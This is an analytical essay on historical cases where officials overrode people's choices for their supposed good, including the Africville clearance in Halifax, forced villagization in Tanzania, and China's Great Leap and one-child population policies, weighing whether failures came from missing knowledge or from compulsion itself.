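# When Experts Overrode People's Choices for Their Own Good: The Historical Record and What It Shows

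## What counts as a benevolent override, and the argument from its history

Governments have moved, treated, sterilized and re-educated people against their will because officials or experts believed they knew better than those people what was good for them. Many of these programs ended badly, and scholars disagree about why. If the planners lacked facts, better data, and perhaps AI, could make the next program safer, but better data would not fix the problem if it lay in overriding people at all.

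Africville was a Black neighbourhood of about 400 people at the north end of Halifax, Nova Scotia. It had no sewers or piped water, and the city dump was close by. In November 1963 the city brought in Albert Rose, a Toronto professor of social work who was behind Canada's first and largest social housing project. He stayed about 48 hours. In *Report of a Visit to Halifax with Particular Respect to Africville* (1963), he advised the council that it needed no further in-depth research and should expropriate and clear the whole community by the end of 1966. Many residents had made clear that they did not want to go. According to the historian Tina Loo (2010), in *Africville and the Dynamics of State Power in Postwar Canada*, Rose told them that leaving was in society's best interests and their own. The city razed Africville. Some former residents were glad to have left, while others moved from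 one marginal rental to another, and some went on welfare for the first time. Halifax formally apologized in 2010. The clearance went wrong even though Rose seems to have meant well and knew a great deal about housing.

### Where the boundary runs

A technocratic override is a decision that officials or experts impose on people, based on claimed expertise about what is good for them. The people affected must have chosen otherwise, or would have if asked, and someone must enforce the decision so that refusing does not stop it. The override is benevolent if the officials or experts sincerely meant it to benefit those people or their community, whether or not it did.

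Paternalism is a narrower idea than benevolent override. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions: one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, does so without the other's consent, and does so only because it believes the interference will promote the other's good. If a government limits how many children each family may have so that the whole district will prosper, that is a benevolent override, but it fails Dworkin's last condition because the gain goes partly to other people. His consent condition is looser than "chose otherwise", because it includes people who neither agree nor refuse, since they don't know what someone is doing to them. The definition of a benevolent override includes these people through the words "or would have done so". *Internal and External Paternalism* has a still wider condition,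 which covers interference that is merely indifferent to a person's values.

Consent is harder to judge in real cases than in definitions. A meeting of Africville residents approved Rose's report in January 1964, which the Mail Star reported under the headline *37 Africville Residents Approve of Rose Report* (1964). Rose thought the residents were ready, even somewhat eager, to negotiate. But the sociologist Donald Clairmont, in a passage that accompanies the Nova Scotia Archives' *Africville Relocation Meeting, Seaview Baptist Church, Halifax, ca. 1962*, recalls that the community at first rejected relocation and that city officials were adamant it had to go. If the city would have demolished Africville anyway after a no vote, the residents were voting only on the terms of their relocation. Africville therefore counts as an override, though a less clear one than a village that soldiers move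 at gunpoint.

Advice falls outside the definition, however insistent, because the person can still reject it. So do "nudges", such as enrolling employees in a pension plan by default but letting them opt out. The definition also excludes preventing harm to others. John Stuart Mill argued that this is the only purpose that justifies using power over an unwilling person, and that the person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". He would not punish anyone simply for being drunk, but he would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty. He admitted that people who ruin themselves usually hurt someone else too, but he allowed coercion only where there was definite damage, or a definite risk of it, to an individual or the public.

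Plunder that only claims to be kind is hard to exclude, because real motives are mixed. Rose's report mentions in passing that the city wanted Africville's site as a reserve of industrial land. A strict reading of Dworkin's "only because" would exclude nearly every case in the history, and Dworkin himself wonders whether the phrase is too strong. A workable rule is to count a case when the planners sincerely believed the people would gain and that belief made a real difference to the decision, whatever other interests also favored it. Counting plunder as benevolence would make sincere planners look worse than they were. But if every disaster were reclassified as plunder after the fact, benevolent planners would be infallible by definition.

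In some cases, it is disputed whether the planners meant well. Denmark says its health authorities fitted intrauterine devices in more than 4,000 Greenlandic women and girls between the 1960s and the mid-1970s, according to AP's *Reports split over whether forced contraception of Greenlandic women and girls constituted genocide* (2026). Many of them say that nobody explained the procedure or obtained their consent. The alleged purpose was to slow population growth, which had risen with better health care and living conditions. Officials could have wanted this for the population's welfare, for administrative convenience or for a much worse reason. Greenland's government commissioned two expert reports, published in August 2026, on whether the campaign was genocide. AP describes the reports as split on that question, but the Cyprus Mail's *Forced birth control in Greenland 'did not constitute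 genocide'* (2026) has both concluding that the campaign violated the women's rights without meeting the legal definition. The case is good evidence about what compulsion does to people, but the uncertainty about its purpose makes it poor evidence about what sincere planners do.

### The inductive argument

The case against benevolent overrides that rests on their history has four steps:

1. Past planners were sincere and confident.
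2. Their overrides often did great harm.
3. A new planner cannot reliably tell that its own case is different.
4. So a general rule against overriding people does better than judging each case on its merits.

Sincerity matters because an honest planner could otherwise dismiss the history as the work of crooks. Halifax is hard to dismiss that way. The people who backed relocation included Black and white clergy, trade unionists and civil rights campaigners, who saw a segregated slum and wanted it gone for the same reasons they wanted segregated schools gone. In 1962 the city's development director advised against simply expropriating the land, the fastest and cheapest option, because he thought it would treat the residents unfairly. Confidence matters because if planners felt equally sure before the successes and the disasters, feeling sure doesn't help them predict which will happen.

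To support the claim that overrides often did harm, we need to know how often they failed, and a list of failures can't show that. The best-known collection of cases, *Seeing Like a State* by the political scientist James C. Scott, covers schemes chosen because they failed, as its subtitle, *How Certain Schemes to Improve the Human Condition Have Failed*, makes clear. Harm also has to be measured against a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the program. In Africville, some residents wanted to rehabilitate the neighbourhood, or to move together into public housing of their own, so the alternative was not necessarily another decade without sewers.

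The argument depends mostly on the claim that a new planner cannot tell. The best direct evidence for that claim comes from research on why large projects run late and over budget. Planners spontaneously take what psychologists call the inside view, judging a project by its own details, rather than the outside view, which looks at how similar projects turned out. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2022) describes a uniqueness bias that reinforces this habit, because people who think their project is one of a kind conclude that it has no precedents to consult. Flyvbjerg argues that truly unique projects are rare and that most are unique only locally. In *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013), he judges the outside view much more likely to give a realistic estimate when forecasters use both methods with equal skill. He grants that it can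 miss unprecedented outcomes and that the right comparison is hard to choose for an unfamiliar technology, but he thinks such projects would benefit especially from it.

Cost overruns differ from ruined lives, so the analogy is limited, but it fits Halifax uncomfortably well. Rose wrote that no community in Canada, and perhaps none in North America, was quite like Africville, and he generously concluded that the residents deserved special terms. But he also had a quarter-century of slum clearance to compare it with. The one difference he named suggested more harm than usual, because clearing Africville would take away many residents' livelihoods, which came from scavenging on the dump, as well as their homes.

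This argument leads easily to a rule against overriding people's choices for their own good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, if people can identify the rare cases in which overriding does more good than harm, and allowing those exceptions does not itself do greater damage, they should write the exceptions into the rule. If they cannot, anyone who judges rules by their consequences should refuse all such exceptions rather than judge cases one by one. Whether the strict rule is better depends on the size of the gains and losses as well as their frequency.

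Mill made a version of this argument in *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote that the strongest argument against the public interfering with purely personal conduct is that, when it does interfere, "the odds are that it ...". When a majority judges how my conduct affects other people, it is judging its own interests, which it knows, but when it judges what is good for me, it relies on general presumptions. These may be false, and even true ones are as likely as not to fit my case badly. I also have far more at stake than the majority does, and far better means of knowing my own feelings and circumstances. Mill meant this argument for adults of ordinary understanding and, notoriously, excluded peoples under colonial rule.

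Mill's targets were majorities and moralists, such as Puritans who closed theatres and temperance campaigners who wanted to ban drink. Experts are a harder case for him. He complains that the public hardly considers the other person's good and consults only its own distaste, which is not a fair description of Rose. And experts do sometimes know better. One Africville family got lead poisoning from burning old car batteries to keep warm, and a doctor knows more about that danger than the family did. But Mill's point about fit still applies to experts. A visitor can know that lead is poisonous without knowing whether this family would be better off in a rented flat across town, among strangers, with a monthly bill. Mill also anticipated the reply that long experience has settled some questions about how to live. He answered it inductively, asking where anyone had seen a public that interfered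 only with what universal experience condemned.

The inductive argument does not assume that choosing for oneself is valuable in itself. In *Paternalism*, Dworkin finds two arguments in Mill, one from consequences and one from the absolute value of free choice, and points out that the first can establish only a presumption against interference, never an absolute ban. The inductive argument is of the first kind. Someone who cares only about health, income and length of life can accept every step of it, because the harms it cites are failures by the planners' own standards. A follower of Kant objects to overriding a rational adult even when it works, and so does not need the history. Because the inductive argument does without that objection, its conclusion depends on the evidence, and a planner who could show a reliably better record would have an answer to it.

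### Missing facts, or something else

Whether a future planner could have such a record depends on why the past ones failed. According to the knowledge explanation, they lacked facts, computing power or local understanding. This idea comes from the Austrian economists, especially Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central office can gather what millions of people know about their own circumstances. DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, reads Scott's *Seeing Like a State* as the final stage of that tradition's long fight against central planning. Scott writes that premodern rulers had no detailed map of their land or subjects. States solved this problem through what he calls legibility: they turned tangled local arrangements of names, measures and land tenure into standard categories that a central office could read. This simplification discards the practical, often unspoken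 local knowledge that Scott calls metis. Trouble follows when the officials are also high modernists, who are very confident that science can redesign a society from above.

According to the structural explanation, some problems remain even when planners are well informed. Planners may impose values that the people do not share. Complaints may not reach anyone with the power to stop a mistake. And people react to coercion the same way whatever its purpose. Mill thought that spirited people would rebel against being forced into prudence and make a show of doing the opposite. A planner with excellent data might predict this rebellion and still be unable to avoid it.

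Scott's account is usually classed as a knowledge explanation, but it is also about power. He argues that the worst disasters require four conditions together: administrative simplification, high-modernist ideology, an authoritarian state and a society too weak to resist. The last two concern power. Levy (2010) adds that Scott's planners reshape the world to make it knowable, and often learn much of what they need for administrative purposes. Those purposes may not be the ones the people care about.

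We can roughly tell the two explanations apart, partly by checking whether the needed facts were available at the time. In Halifax, many were. Rose called Africville one of the most intensively studied communities in North America, and the city had data on its residents' ages, incomes, jobs and rehousing preferences. The brief that led to his visit listed a strong sense of community among its reasons for special treatment. Rose warned of a "very real danger" that relocation would push more families onto public assistance, and he proposed job training and other help to prevent it. But according to Clairmont, virtually none of the promised training and education happened.

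Some evidence suggests that missing knowledge was the problem. Gus Wedderburn, a Black educator and lawyer who chaired the committee that had asked for Rose, later listened to former residents describe what they had lost and decided that he had not understood the place. Holding up a photograph of Africville, he said, "I did not see the flowers." Loo thinks missing knowledge was not the main trouble. Only 14 of the nearly 400 residents had registered deeds, so the social worker who carried out the relocation had to learn from older neighbours who owned what. Loo argues that the tragedy occurred partly because the city was able to use this local knowledge. In her account, officials recognized needs for housing, schooling and work, but their scheme made no provision for belonging. Her reading seems better in this case, since the file recorded the strong sense of community before Rose arrived.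 But officials can have a fact on file and still be unable, in practice, to use it. The fair test is whether somebody put the objection to the people deciding, in a form they could act on, and they went ahead anyway.

If ignorance caused the harm, better-informed programs should have done better. That comparison can mislead, however, because a government that asks people about their lives may also be one that lets them refuse. The best evidence would come from applying the same measure, based on the same knowledge, to two groups, one free to choose and the other compelled, preferably assigned by lot. If missing information causes all the harm, both groups should fare alike. If the compelled group does worse, something about the compulsion is responsible, and gathering more information won't remove it. Both explanations can be true, in proportions that vary by program.

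### Failure by whose standard

A program can fail by the planners' own goals or in the judgement of the people it overrode, and the two judgements often differ. The Halifax relocation cleared the slum but only partly achieved the integration and better lives that its planners expected to follow. The residents disagreed about the move. Loo reports that the oldest people and the families with the deepest roots were the most reluctant to leave, while a handful who had married into the community were the most willing. Their answers may also depend on when someone asks, because people can come to value a change they fought, or can lower their expectations until they stop complaining. An outsider would find it hard to tell these two responses apart.

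Failure by each of the two standards supports a different explanation. A planner who wants more grain and gets less has probably misunderstood something about farming, and better information might well have helped. When planners hit their target and the people still count the result as a loss, the two sides disagree about the goal. Better information does little to settle that disagreement and can even make things worse. If the aim in Greenland was fewer births, a fuller register of women of childbearing age would have helped the health service reach more of them.

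## Planning from a simplified picture: forced villages in Tanzania

Scott's account of how sincere planners wreck what they set out to improve begins with the simplification he calls legibility. Officials then design a standard plan around the few features they have recorded, such as where people live and what they can pay, and enforce it everywhere. This destroys the unrecorded habits and arrangements that had kept the old system working.

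His first example, which he summarized in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), is forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, where officials wanted to know how much revenue the crown's woods could yield each year. Foresters sorted the trees into five sizes, used the geometry of a cone to estimate the timber in each size, counted the trees in a sample area and worked out how much they could cut. Their tables left out whatever brought the crown no money, including leaves for fodder, bark for medicine and twigs for kindling. They then replanted the woods to match the tables, with Norway spruce or Scotch pine, all of one age and in straight rows. For nearly a century the new forests gave steady, cheap timber. Then growth fell steeply. Clearing away underbrush and dead wood had driven out the insects, birds and mammals that help to build soil, and trees of a single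 species and age were vulnerable to disease and storms.

This was mostly a failure of knowledge. The foresters did not understand the soil, and the damage took nearly a century to appear. Villagers lost the use of the woods, but in Scott's telling their resistance had nothing to do with the decline. DeLong fairly asks why Scott opens with German forestry rather than England's agricultural revolution, where systematic experiments taught farmers a good deal about crop rotation and soil nutrients. Applying science to the land did not ruin the English farmers, perhaps because a bad rotation shows up within a few harvests.

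Scott thinks simplification leads to disaster only in combination with three other conditions: high-modernist ideology, an authoritarian state and a society too weak to resist. Schansblog (2018) quotes him calling such administrative tools "unremarkable" on their own, and they can be useful. People in Durham, Connecticut, call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Those names suit both towns, but an ambulance driver needs to hear "Route 77". Better information does not weaken the state or strengthen the society. It may not even correct the simplification or the ideology, since a fuller register means more administrative ordering, and a confident planner with more data may become more confident.

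### From persuasion to force

Tanzania in the 1970s had all four conditions. Julius Nyerere, its leader from independence in 1961, made his party the only legal one. The 1967 census counted about 12 million people, nearly 95% of them rural, and the country had more than 120 ethnic groups. Most families lived in scattered hamlets. In a passage DeLong reproduces from Scott's book, Nyerere argued, reasonably, that unless people lived in villages they could not use tractors or have schools, hospitals and clean water, and that no power company could run a line to every isolated homestead. He also wanted villagers to farm together with modern methods, and he wanted to unite the country's many peoples into one nation. He called the policy *ujamaa*, roughly "familyhood".

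Mapolu's *Tanzania*, a Marxist critique of the country's rural policies, disputes the stated motive and argues that the program was really about control. A peasant with a hoe and plenty of empty land nearby can move away, or stop growing cotton when the price is bad, but this is harder in a large village where an official is watching. Both motives may have played a part. But Nyerere often worked in the villages for weeks at a time, which suggests that he believed in them.

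His government already had some evidence about planned settlements. After independence, it had moved selected farmers onto supervised schemes on the World Bank's recommendation. By the end of 1965, there were 23 schemes with about 3,400 families. Officials controlled the land, tools and seeds, sold the harvest, and paid the settlers whatever remained after costs. The schemes were very expensive and produced little. Settlers came to think of themselves as government employees, and those who felt underpaid often left. The government abandoned this approach in 1966.

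Next it tried persuasion. Officials offered schools, clean water and dispensaries to people who would move, and by 1973 they counted more than 5,000 ujamaa villages with about two million inhabitants. Some of these villages prospered, others were badly mismanaged, and after five years there was little sign of a breakthrough in farming. In 1973 the government changed both its goal and its method. It cared less about whether people farmed together and more about whether they lived together, and it began to move them whether they agreed or not. Mapolu gives these figures for the mainland:

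| | People in villages | Share of population | Villages | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 531,000 | under 5% | 1,956 | 271 |
| 1974, after persuasion and some local operations | 2.0 million | 14% | 5,628 | 360 |
| After the first full year of compulsion | 9.2 million | about 60% | 6,384 | 1,433 |
| 1977 | over 13 million | 79% | 7,300 | 1,849 |

In the first year of forced resettlement, the number of villages rose by only about 13%, while the average village became four times as large. People who had lived among their own fields now lived in small towns, often in straight rows of closely built houses.

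Estimates of how many people moved vary widely. Mapolu says as many as nine million moved between 1973 and 1975. Askew (2008), in *Les villages tanzaniens ujamaa 40 ans plus tard*, gives about 10 million between 1967 and 1977, while DeLong's summary of Scott gives five million farmers and their families between 1973 and 1976. The number is hard to establish partly because some regions already had large farming villages, so people could live in a registered village without having moved. Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues (2025), in *State Building in a Diverse Society*, add that most people moved less than 8 kilometres, and that in most places they did not resist violently. Officials did use violence in some places.

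### What went wrong on the farms

Farmers who lived eight kilometres from their fields could not guard their crops or control pests. Officials put many villages beside all-weather roads, where the land was unfamiliar to the farmers or unsuited to their crops, and others on high ground with poor soil. Crowding people and animals together encouraged cholera and livestock epidemics. Herders who had to bring their cattle back to one village ruined the grazing around it. Many farmers traditionally moved their plots to balance the land's resources against their needs, which was hard to do from a fixed village of 1,800 people.

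The planners also overlooked how local people understood their environment. *Operation Vijiji and Local Ecological Consciousness* (2007), a study of the eastern Iraqw country, argues that discussions of the failure have focused on tangible causes and neglected people's environmental concerns, which came from their cosmology. Problems continued after the relocations ended. In *Operation Vijiji and its Aftermath*, Paresso (2018) connects villagization and the nationalization of land with four decades of land disputes in Mbulu district.

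Better information could have prevented some of the siting errors, but much of it was already available from the farmers, who knew which soils were poor. Officials were in a hurry, and according to Scott they insisted that they alone had useful knowledge. Nyerere himself wrote that it might sometimes be necessary to make farmers grow a set acreage of a crop until they realized that it gave them a more secure living. A planner who expects people to thank him later can dismiss almost any complaint. The government also closed the channels through which complaints could have reached it. In 1972 it abolished the elected district and town councils, on the advice of an American consultancy, and in 1975 the marketing co-operatives, which had answered to their farmer members. The new villages elected their own governments, but these had little power over the central bureaucracy that had taken over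 the councils' work. By 1984 the government was planning to bring back both the councils and the co-operatives.

It is harder to say how much villagization reduced the harvest. Between 1978–79 and 1980–81, the state's purchases of maize fell from 223,000 tons to 105,000, rice from 52,000 to 5,000, and millet and sorghum from 40,000 and 58,000 to nothing. But these figures cover only what farmers sold to the state. The state grain corporation paid them about a third of what consumers paid, and by this time most government agencies were handing out promissory notes that they honoured late, in part or not at all, so food went to the black market. Some coffee growers uprooted their trees to plant food, and some cashew growers burned theirs. Mapolu rules out drought, since the decade's rainfall figures don't fit the shortages, and thinks the main cause was probably a go-slow by the peasants. But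 war with Uganda broke out in 1978, and a global debt crisis strained the budget soon afterwards, so villagization was not the only cause.

If Mapolu is right about the go-slow, better maps would have fixed only part of the problem. Farmers on good soil would still have had little reason to grow grain for a buyer who might not pay, and they no longer had a co-operative to complain to.

The promised services arrived, at least in part. Carlitz and colleagues report that one of them, Philip Osafo-Kwaako, found in his 2012 doctoral thesis that formerly villagized areas had better schooling and public services but lower consumption. Nyerere had argued that villages would bring both services and a higher standard of living.

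### What the children learned

Carlitz and colleagues studied a different aim, national unity. By the end of 1976 more than 80% of rural Tanzanians lived in registered villages, and the program had reached nearly every district, so the researchers could not compare villagized places with untouched ones. Instead they relied on differences in how zealously local officials had pursued the program. In the average district 95% of the rural population lived in registered villages in 1978, but in one district only 52% did.

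They combined these differences between districts with differences in age. The government had nationalized the schools and added a subject called Political Education, which taught loyalty to the nation over the tribe and began in the fourth grade. Children born between 1960 and 1971 were young enough to take it in the new villages. People born between 1948 and 1959 also experienced the resettlement, but were past that age when the program began. The researchers compared the gap between the younger and older groups in heavily villagized districts with the same gap in less villagized ones. This comparison removes the effects of permanent differences between districts and of anything that affected a whole generation across a region. The researchers had to assume that the two gaps would have been the same without the policy.

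The outcome comes from surveys in 2005 and 2008 that asked people how strongly they felt Tanzanian as opposed to members of their ethnic group. The main sample was 849 people in 52 districts. For each additional 8 percentage points or so of the rural population living in villagized settlements (one standard deviation), the younger group identified 0.23 standard deviations more strongly with the nation, or about a fifth of one step on the survey's five-step scale. The average answer was already close to the Tanzanian end of the scale, which left little room for a larger increase.

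The result held up against most of the obvious objections. When the researchers controlled for other characteristics of the districts one at a time, such as wealth, roads, colonial missions and national feeling in 1967, the estimates were between 0.15 and 0.24. They knew where people lived when surveyed but not where they had gone to school, so the result could partly reflect people who disliked the policy moving to places where it was weaker. They calculate that such moves could explain at most 36% of the effect, even under strong assumptions. They also say that going from no villagization to complete villagization would shift a person from feeling mainly a member of an ethnic group to feeling mainly Tanzanian. This estimate is less reliable because no district in the data was anywhere near zero villagization.

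The researchers attribute the effect to the schools rather than to the move alone. Older people in heavily villagized districts do not feel more Tanzanian, as they should if resettlement by itself had produced the effect. The effect appears among people who finished primary school and is not significant among those who did not, though the difference between these groups is imprecisely measured. It also fades among children who reached school age after the program ended, even though the school buildings remained. Mixing with children of other groups is a less likely explanation, since the effect was no larger in more diverse districts. Gratitude for higher earnings does not explain it either, because the younger group ended up with lower incomes and less wealth.

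The curriculum was national, but it had more effect where villagization had gone further. Carlitz and colleagues think this is because resettlement had broken up old loyalties and replaced traditional leaders with state officials. The study cannot show what the same lessons would have achieved if families had been free to stay where they were.

The same lessons seem to have taught deference. The younger group in more villagized districts agreed more often that citizens should respect authority rather than question their leaders (0.17 standard deviations), and that people are like children and the government should look after them like a parent (0.23). They were also somewhat more favourable to one-party rule and less likely to have joined with others to raise an issue, but both differences could be due to chance. They did not trust other ethnic groups any more than before.

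By Nyerere's own standard, this part of the program worked. It may have done a great deal to keep the peace, since Tanzania has had very little internal conflict for so diverse a country, while Mozambique and Ethiopia, which also forced people into villages, went through long civil wars. But three countries are too few to show that it did. The success also makes it harder to judge the program by asking the people who went through it, because the government that moved families also taught their children that the state is like a parent, which influenced the opinions a later survey would collect.

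The government succeeded in schooling, where it set the syllabus and pupils had to attend. It had no such control over farming, which depended on the soil and on the willing work of millions of adults.

### A plan that people could decline

During the same two decades, Tanzania's government also planned new neighbourhoods on empty land at the edges of seven cities. With money from the World Bank, it marked out regular plots, laid roads (mostly unpaved) and installed water mains. Households could then take a plot for a fee and build their own homes, an approach planners called "sites and services". The straight boundaries and formal plots made these neighbourhoods highly legible to officials. The planners had not consulted the future residents, who were not yet a community, but a family that disliked the plan did not have to take a plot.

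*Planning Ahead for Better Neighborhoods* (Michaels, Nigmatulina and colleagues, 2020) examined 12 of these neighbourhoods more than three decades later. It compared small blocks of land inside each boundary with blocks up to 500 metres outside it, all of them empty at the start. Land on either side of a boundary is usually similar, so a sudden change there probably comes from the plan. In the three cities with detailed surveys, buildings inside covered about 50% more ground and were 23 percentage points more likely to have electricity, which the project had not supplied. The researchers estimate that houses inside were worth about 56% more. In Dar es Salaam, they estimate that land gained at least $75 to $100 in value per square metre, against a total cost of at most $13.

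Some of this gain reflects who bought the plots. When the researchers compared houses with the same owner on both sides of the line, the quality advantage shrank by up to a third. The planners also deliberately excluded the poorest, apparently aiming for households between the 20th and 60th income percentiles. Richer people moved in over time, but in 2012 about 45% of adults there still had no more than a primary education.

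The same project also brought roads and water to 12 existing slums, where people kept the homes they had built. This preserved much more of what was already there than a blank grid does, but housing in the upgraded slums was no better than in nearby areas, and in some respects worse. The new roads and pipes seem to have decayed. The comparison is weaker here because the slums differed from their surroundings at the start, but it counts against always preferring what has grown up locally.

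House plots differ from farms, and people who apply for something differ from people whom officials move, so we cannot infer from the neighbourhoods how voluntary villages would have turned out. But the neighbourhoods do show that the same state, in the same period, could succeed with a standard plan based on a simplified picture. The planners supplied a framework and let residents decide what to build. If a plan was bad, people could turn it down, and the planners would have seen the empty plots. Villagization gave officials no such signal, because they moved people into the villages whether or not the villages were any good.

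The new neighbourhoods involved some compulsion. The slum works had displaced some of the first families who got the chance to buy plots.

### When officials are afraid to report

Scott thinks the weakness of the Tanzanian state and the peasants' ability to run away, smuggle and stall limited the damage from villagization. Chinese peasants had fewer ways to evade the state. In 1958 the Communist Party merged the country's collective farms into enormous people's communes and promised a leap in output. A local official who reported an ordinary harvest risked denunciation as a rightist, so officials competed to report huge harvests. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, when the true figure was about 200 million. It then took grain from the countryside as though the reports were true, and tens of millions of people died in a famine that lasted until 1961.

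Beijing's planners lacked facts, as the knowledge explanation would predict, but they lacked them because the people who had them were afraid to pass them on. A faster computer in the capital would have added up the same false numbers. An independent measurement of the harvest could have helped if someone had been willing to bring it to Mao Zedong. In 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the campaign in a private letter to Mao. Mao had him dismissed and began a new hunt for rightists, which gave local officials even more reason to exaggerate.

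### What Scott adds to Hayek

DeLong complains mainly that *Seeing Like a State* largely repeats Hayek without crediting him. He finds only six references to Hayek in Scott's index, most of them in passing, and suspects that Scott was afraid of looking like a free-market conservative. Scott insists that his argument applies to large corporations as much as to states. DeLong considers this unproven at best, since companies that ignore their workers' skills tend to lose business to companies that don't.

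Henry Farrell gives Scott some support on this point. In a comment reprinted in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, he argues that global markets depend on standard grades and categories, which destroy local knowledge too. Levy accepts that markets flatten local differences but objects to treating market and state pressure as equal. A landowner offered a high price may be tempted to sell but can refuse, whereas the Union Army gave American Indians no such choice. Levy's distinction seems the important one for judging overrides, and it has little to do with how much the buyer or the army knows.

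DeLong also doubts that people are always safer when the state knows little about them. In his reply to Scott's 2010 essay, he describes the late Roman Empire, where great landlords hired away the emperor's soldiers to use as thugs against their tenants. The emperor Justinian knew too little about what happened in the countryside to stop it. One tenant whose cattle had died wrote to his landlord calling himself a "wretched slave", though he was legally free. Local arrangements can be oppressive too, and sometimes only a well-informed central government can end them.

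Even so, Scott's book adds to Hayek's argument that planners fail because the knowledge they need never reaches them. It describes planners who rebuild society until they can know it. Levy traces this idea back to Adam Smith, who compared the overconfident reformer to a man arranging chess pieces and forgetting that each piece has "a principle of motion of its own". Smith also thought that such rulers see little wrong with a country except the obstacles to their own will, which they then try to remove. Tanzania's government did much the same when it abolished the councils and co-operatives, the bodies most likely to report that the new villages were in the wrong place. By 1977 about nine-tenths of the rural population lived in villages where officials could find them, more than any earlier government there had managed.

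## Forecasts and quotas: population control in China and India

After Mao Zedong died in 1976, China's new leaders wanted to raise income per person quickly, and they decided that this required limiting the population as well as increasing total income. Planners reduced families to one number, much as Tanzania's planners had reduced the countryside to a list of villages. The number was the total fertility rate, which is how many children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates. According to *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2018), China's planners planned population as they planned goods. The country had about 980 million people in 1980, and the government wanted no more than 1.2 billion in 2000.

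### A missile scientist's model

The strictest plan for getting there came from Song Jian, a missile scientist. UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) recounts that Song had trained in the Soviet Union in cybernetics, the control of machine systems, and had the backing of Qian Xuesen, Mao's trusted science adviser. *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), by the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, traces how Song, between 1978 and 1980, borrowed and altered the work of the Club of Rome, which had sponsored computer models that warned of limits to the world's growth.

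Control theory uses a description of a system, a rule for how the system changes, and an input the controller can adjust. An engineer guiding a missile knows its position and speed, and adjusts the steering to bring it to a target. Song described a population by the number of people at each age. Each year some people die, the survivors get a year older, and women of childbearing age have babies at a given fertility rate. Fertility is the input, so the controller looks for the fertility rates over time that will bring the population to the desired size by the desired date. Greenhalgh told Marketplace (2010) that Song's formulas for missiles and for people were identical and only the inputs changed.

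This is sound as accounting, and demographers everywhere project populations in much the same way. But a government cannot set fertility the way an engineer sets the angle of a fin. It can only put pressure on couples, who may comply, hide a child, or marry earlier than they otherwise would have.

According to *Is China's Low Fertility Rate Caused by the Population Control Policy?* (Liu, Rios-Avila and Han, 2020), Song's group thought China's resources could support at most 700 million people in 2080. Two children per couple would not bring the population down to that level by then, so the group recommended one. The recommendation therefore depended on the 700 million target at least as much as on any forecast. The frightening part, though, was Song's forecast that China would have 4.3 billion people by 2080 if women went on having three children each.

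### The same forecast by hand

We can roughly reproduce that number with simple arithmetic. A population replaces itself when women have about 2.1 children each. The extra 0.1 mostly makes up for girls who die young and for the slight surplus of boys at birth. If women have three children, each generation is 3 ÷ 2.1 = 1.43 times as large as the one before. Chinese mothers in the 1970s were about 29 on average when they gave birth, so a century spans about 3.45 generations. Over that century, the population grows by a factor of 1.43^3.45, or about 3.4, from 980 million to about 3.4 billion. Song's figure is higher mainly because China's population was young in 1980, with many future parents and few old people.

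Here is the same sum for other fertility rates, each held constant for the whole century:

| Children per woman | Each generation compared with the last | Growth over 100 years | Population in 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 1.71 | 6.4 times | 6.3 billion |
| 3.0 | 1.43 | 3.4 times | 3.4 billion |
| 2.5 | 1.19 | 1.8 times | 1.8 billion |
| 2.1 | 1.00 | none | 980 million |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | falls by 69% | 310 million |

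Song took his fertility rate of 3.0 from a 1975 survey. Better data later put the rate for that year at about 3.6. Wang and colleagues found a footnote in a 1985 book where Song and a co-author wrote that this difference had no effect on the projection, but the table shows that it nearly doubles the result.

Song's fertility rate of 3.0 was close to the truth when the leaders saw his forecast, since the actual rate had fallen to about 2.8 by 1979. His mistake was to assume that a rate which had halved in ten years would stay constant for the next hundred. If women had instead had three children for one more generation and 2.1 after that, by the same arithmetic the population would have grown by a factor of 1.43 and stopped at 1.4 billion. Allowing for the young population would raise this figure somewhat. A critic of the policy writing in the Taipei Times (2023) thinks China's population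 would have peaked at about 1.6 billion without any restrictions.

### What the critics told the leaders

Liang Zhongtang, a Communist Party intellectual, argued against Song in the key meetings. He said the policy would do terrible harm to rural families, many of whom found it unthinkable to have only one child. Salvo's *China Bound*, a review of Greenhalgh's book on the policy, quotes Liang's 1979 prediction that within a few decades China would have 150 million "gloomy and lonely old people".

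Liang also proposed letting couples have two children if they married late and spaced the births widely. In 1985 Greenhalgh and the demographer John Bongaarts calculated that his plan could keep the population under the official target of 1.2 billion in 2000. Under the stricter policy, China missed that target, with about 1.27 billion people that year. The comparison favors Liang's plan because it sets a projection against an actual result, and people would have broken his rules too. But the leaders did have a less drastic proposal from someone who accepted their aim of slowing growth.

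Song won partly because he had a computer. Liang told Marketplace (2010) that Song could work out a hundred years of population figures within an hour, at a time when hardly anyone had one. Greenhalgh thinks the data behind those figures were flimsy, but officials who had never seen a computer model could not tell whether such precise figures were accurate. Song reportedly told some American specialists that people would believe anything he said because he was a mathematician.

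### From two children to one

China had already cut its birth rate drastically without Song's help. Provinces began campaigning for smaller families in 1971, and in 1973 the government announced a national policy called "later, longer, fewer", meaning later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children. According to *Assessing the impact of the “one-child policy” in China* (Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng, 2019), women in cities were to wait until 25 to marry and men until 28, and a couple could have two children; in the countryside, the ages were 23 and 25, and the limit was three children. Fertility fell from almost six children per woman in 1970 to fewer than three at the end of the decade. Wang and colleagues point out that no demographers helped to design the policy.

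Gietel-Basten and colleagues call the one-child policy's predecessor mild, in that couples could choose their method of contraception. Liu and colleagues describe a harsher policy. Village enforcers kept records of pregnancies, and couples with two children had to use contraception, such as an intrauterine device (IUD), or accept sterilization. Officials refused to register children born over the quota, and unregistered children had no right to food coupons or schooling. A woman who worked in a city factory and became pregnant outside the plan could lose her job if she refused an abortion. So comparing the one-child policy with its predecessor means comparing two policies that overrode couples' choices, one more strictly than the other.

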